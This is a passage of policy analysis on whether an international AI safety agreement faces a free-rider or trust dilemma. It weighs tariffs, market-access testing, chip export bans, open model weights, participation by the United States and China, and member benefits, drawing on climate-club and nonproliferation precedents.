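### Whether AI safety is a free-rider problem

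No one appears to have built a numerical model of an AI agreement comparable to Nordhaus's. Finke considers treating the most important states as rational actors with measurable beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, but keeps his own analysis qualitative.

Modeling this would first require settling whether N gains by staying out. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, a race could lead to war between great powers, loss of control over the system, or extreme concentration of power at home.

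Suppose, in the earlier example, that the safety law brings each state €300 million, but only if all ten states adopt it, because one dangerous system anywhere would ruin the result for everyone. If the nine others adopt the law, N gains a net €200 million by joining and nothing by staying out, so it needs no penalty. But if N suspects that one of them will cheat, it expects to spend €100 million for nothing. Reliable inspections would then do more than tariffs to persuade it to join.

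This argument fits superintelligence better than it fits Company F's model. N gains tax revenue and jobs from F's sales, while much of the possible harm would fall on other countries. N also might not believe the danger is serious, in which case it would see only the disadvantages of joining.

### Market access, downloads and chips

Market access is likely to influence F more than N. F would probably have its model tested to keep its customers in the party states. If F lost those customers, N's government would bear only part of the loss, and it might value its independence more. The party states could therefore get much of the safety they want by requiring tests for market access, even if N never signed.

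Downloadable models weaken this pressure. If F gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere, it has little to lose from a closed market. Party states also have less to withhold, because people in N can download the open models that developers in those states publish.

Few countries can make the most advanced chips, so a chip ban could hurt N even if the club were too small to win a general tariff war. But Nordhaus's tariffs earn money for the members, whereas a chip ban reduces their companies' sales. A ban also encourages N to build its own chip industry, so the ban's effect may fade.

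China's experience suggests that a large outsider can withstand considerable pressure. The United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China since October 2022, yet Finke estimates that Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Those controls were not meant to make China join a safety agreement, so they do not show whether such a demand would succeed. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which many electronics and car manufacturers need, and suspended them only after a deal with the United States.

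### An agreement without the United States or China

Scholefield and colleagues conclude that an AI safety treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. The climate models support this, since a club becomes much stronger when the largest economies help to found it. If both countries belonged to the AI agreement, N would have few other places to buy chips or sell AI services. If either stayed out, it could sell chips to N and buy N's AI services. Hufbauer and colleagues call a country that helps a target in this way a "black knight".

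Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign and that only weaker states remain outside. Even then, he expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, because they would lose little materially from a violation. He recommends a notice period of only four months because an outsider that catches up could give members a reason to leave. He chose that length partly because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build.

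If the United States or China stayed out of an agreement, its members would have to pressure one of the states best able to resist. They could still require tests for models sold in their own markets, and a foreign developer might comply to keep its customers there. But general tariffs meant to force either government to sign would probably lead it to retaliate before it signed.

### Rewards and relief

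Members can also make joining more attractive. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help member states with peaceful uses of those technologies. An AI agreement could similarly offer shared computing capacity or help with safety testing. In the first example, a members-only benefit worth €80 million a year would persuade N to join without any penalty. Split equally, it would cost each of the other nine states about €9 million, less than the €30 million each would gain from N's law.

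Nordhaus distrusts such payments because members may keep bargaining over them. If three regions each receive 100 from a shared gain of 300, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The Montreal fund limited this problem by paying for agreed extra costs in developing countries. An AI fund with a similar rule could pay for testers in poorer states, but N might be too rich to qualify.

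The members must also be willing to end the pressure once the target complies. Wasil and colleagues recount how sanctions and negotiations led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had violated it. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. As the sanctions intensified, Iran began to abandon its commitments. If N expected the party states to do the same as the United States, it would have less reason to adopt burdensome safeguards in return for access to their markets.
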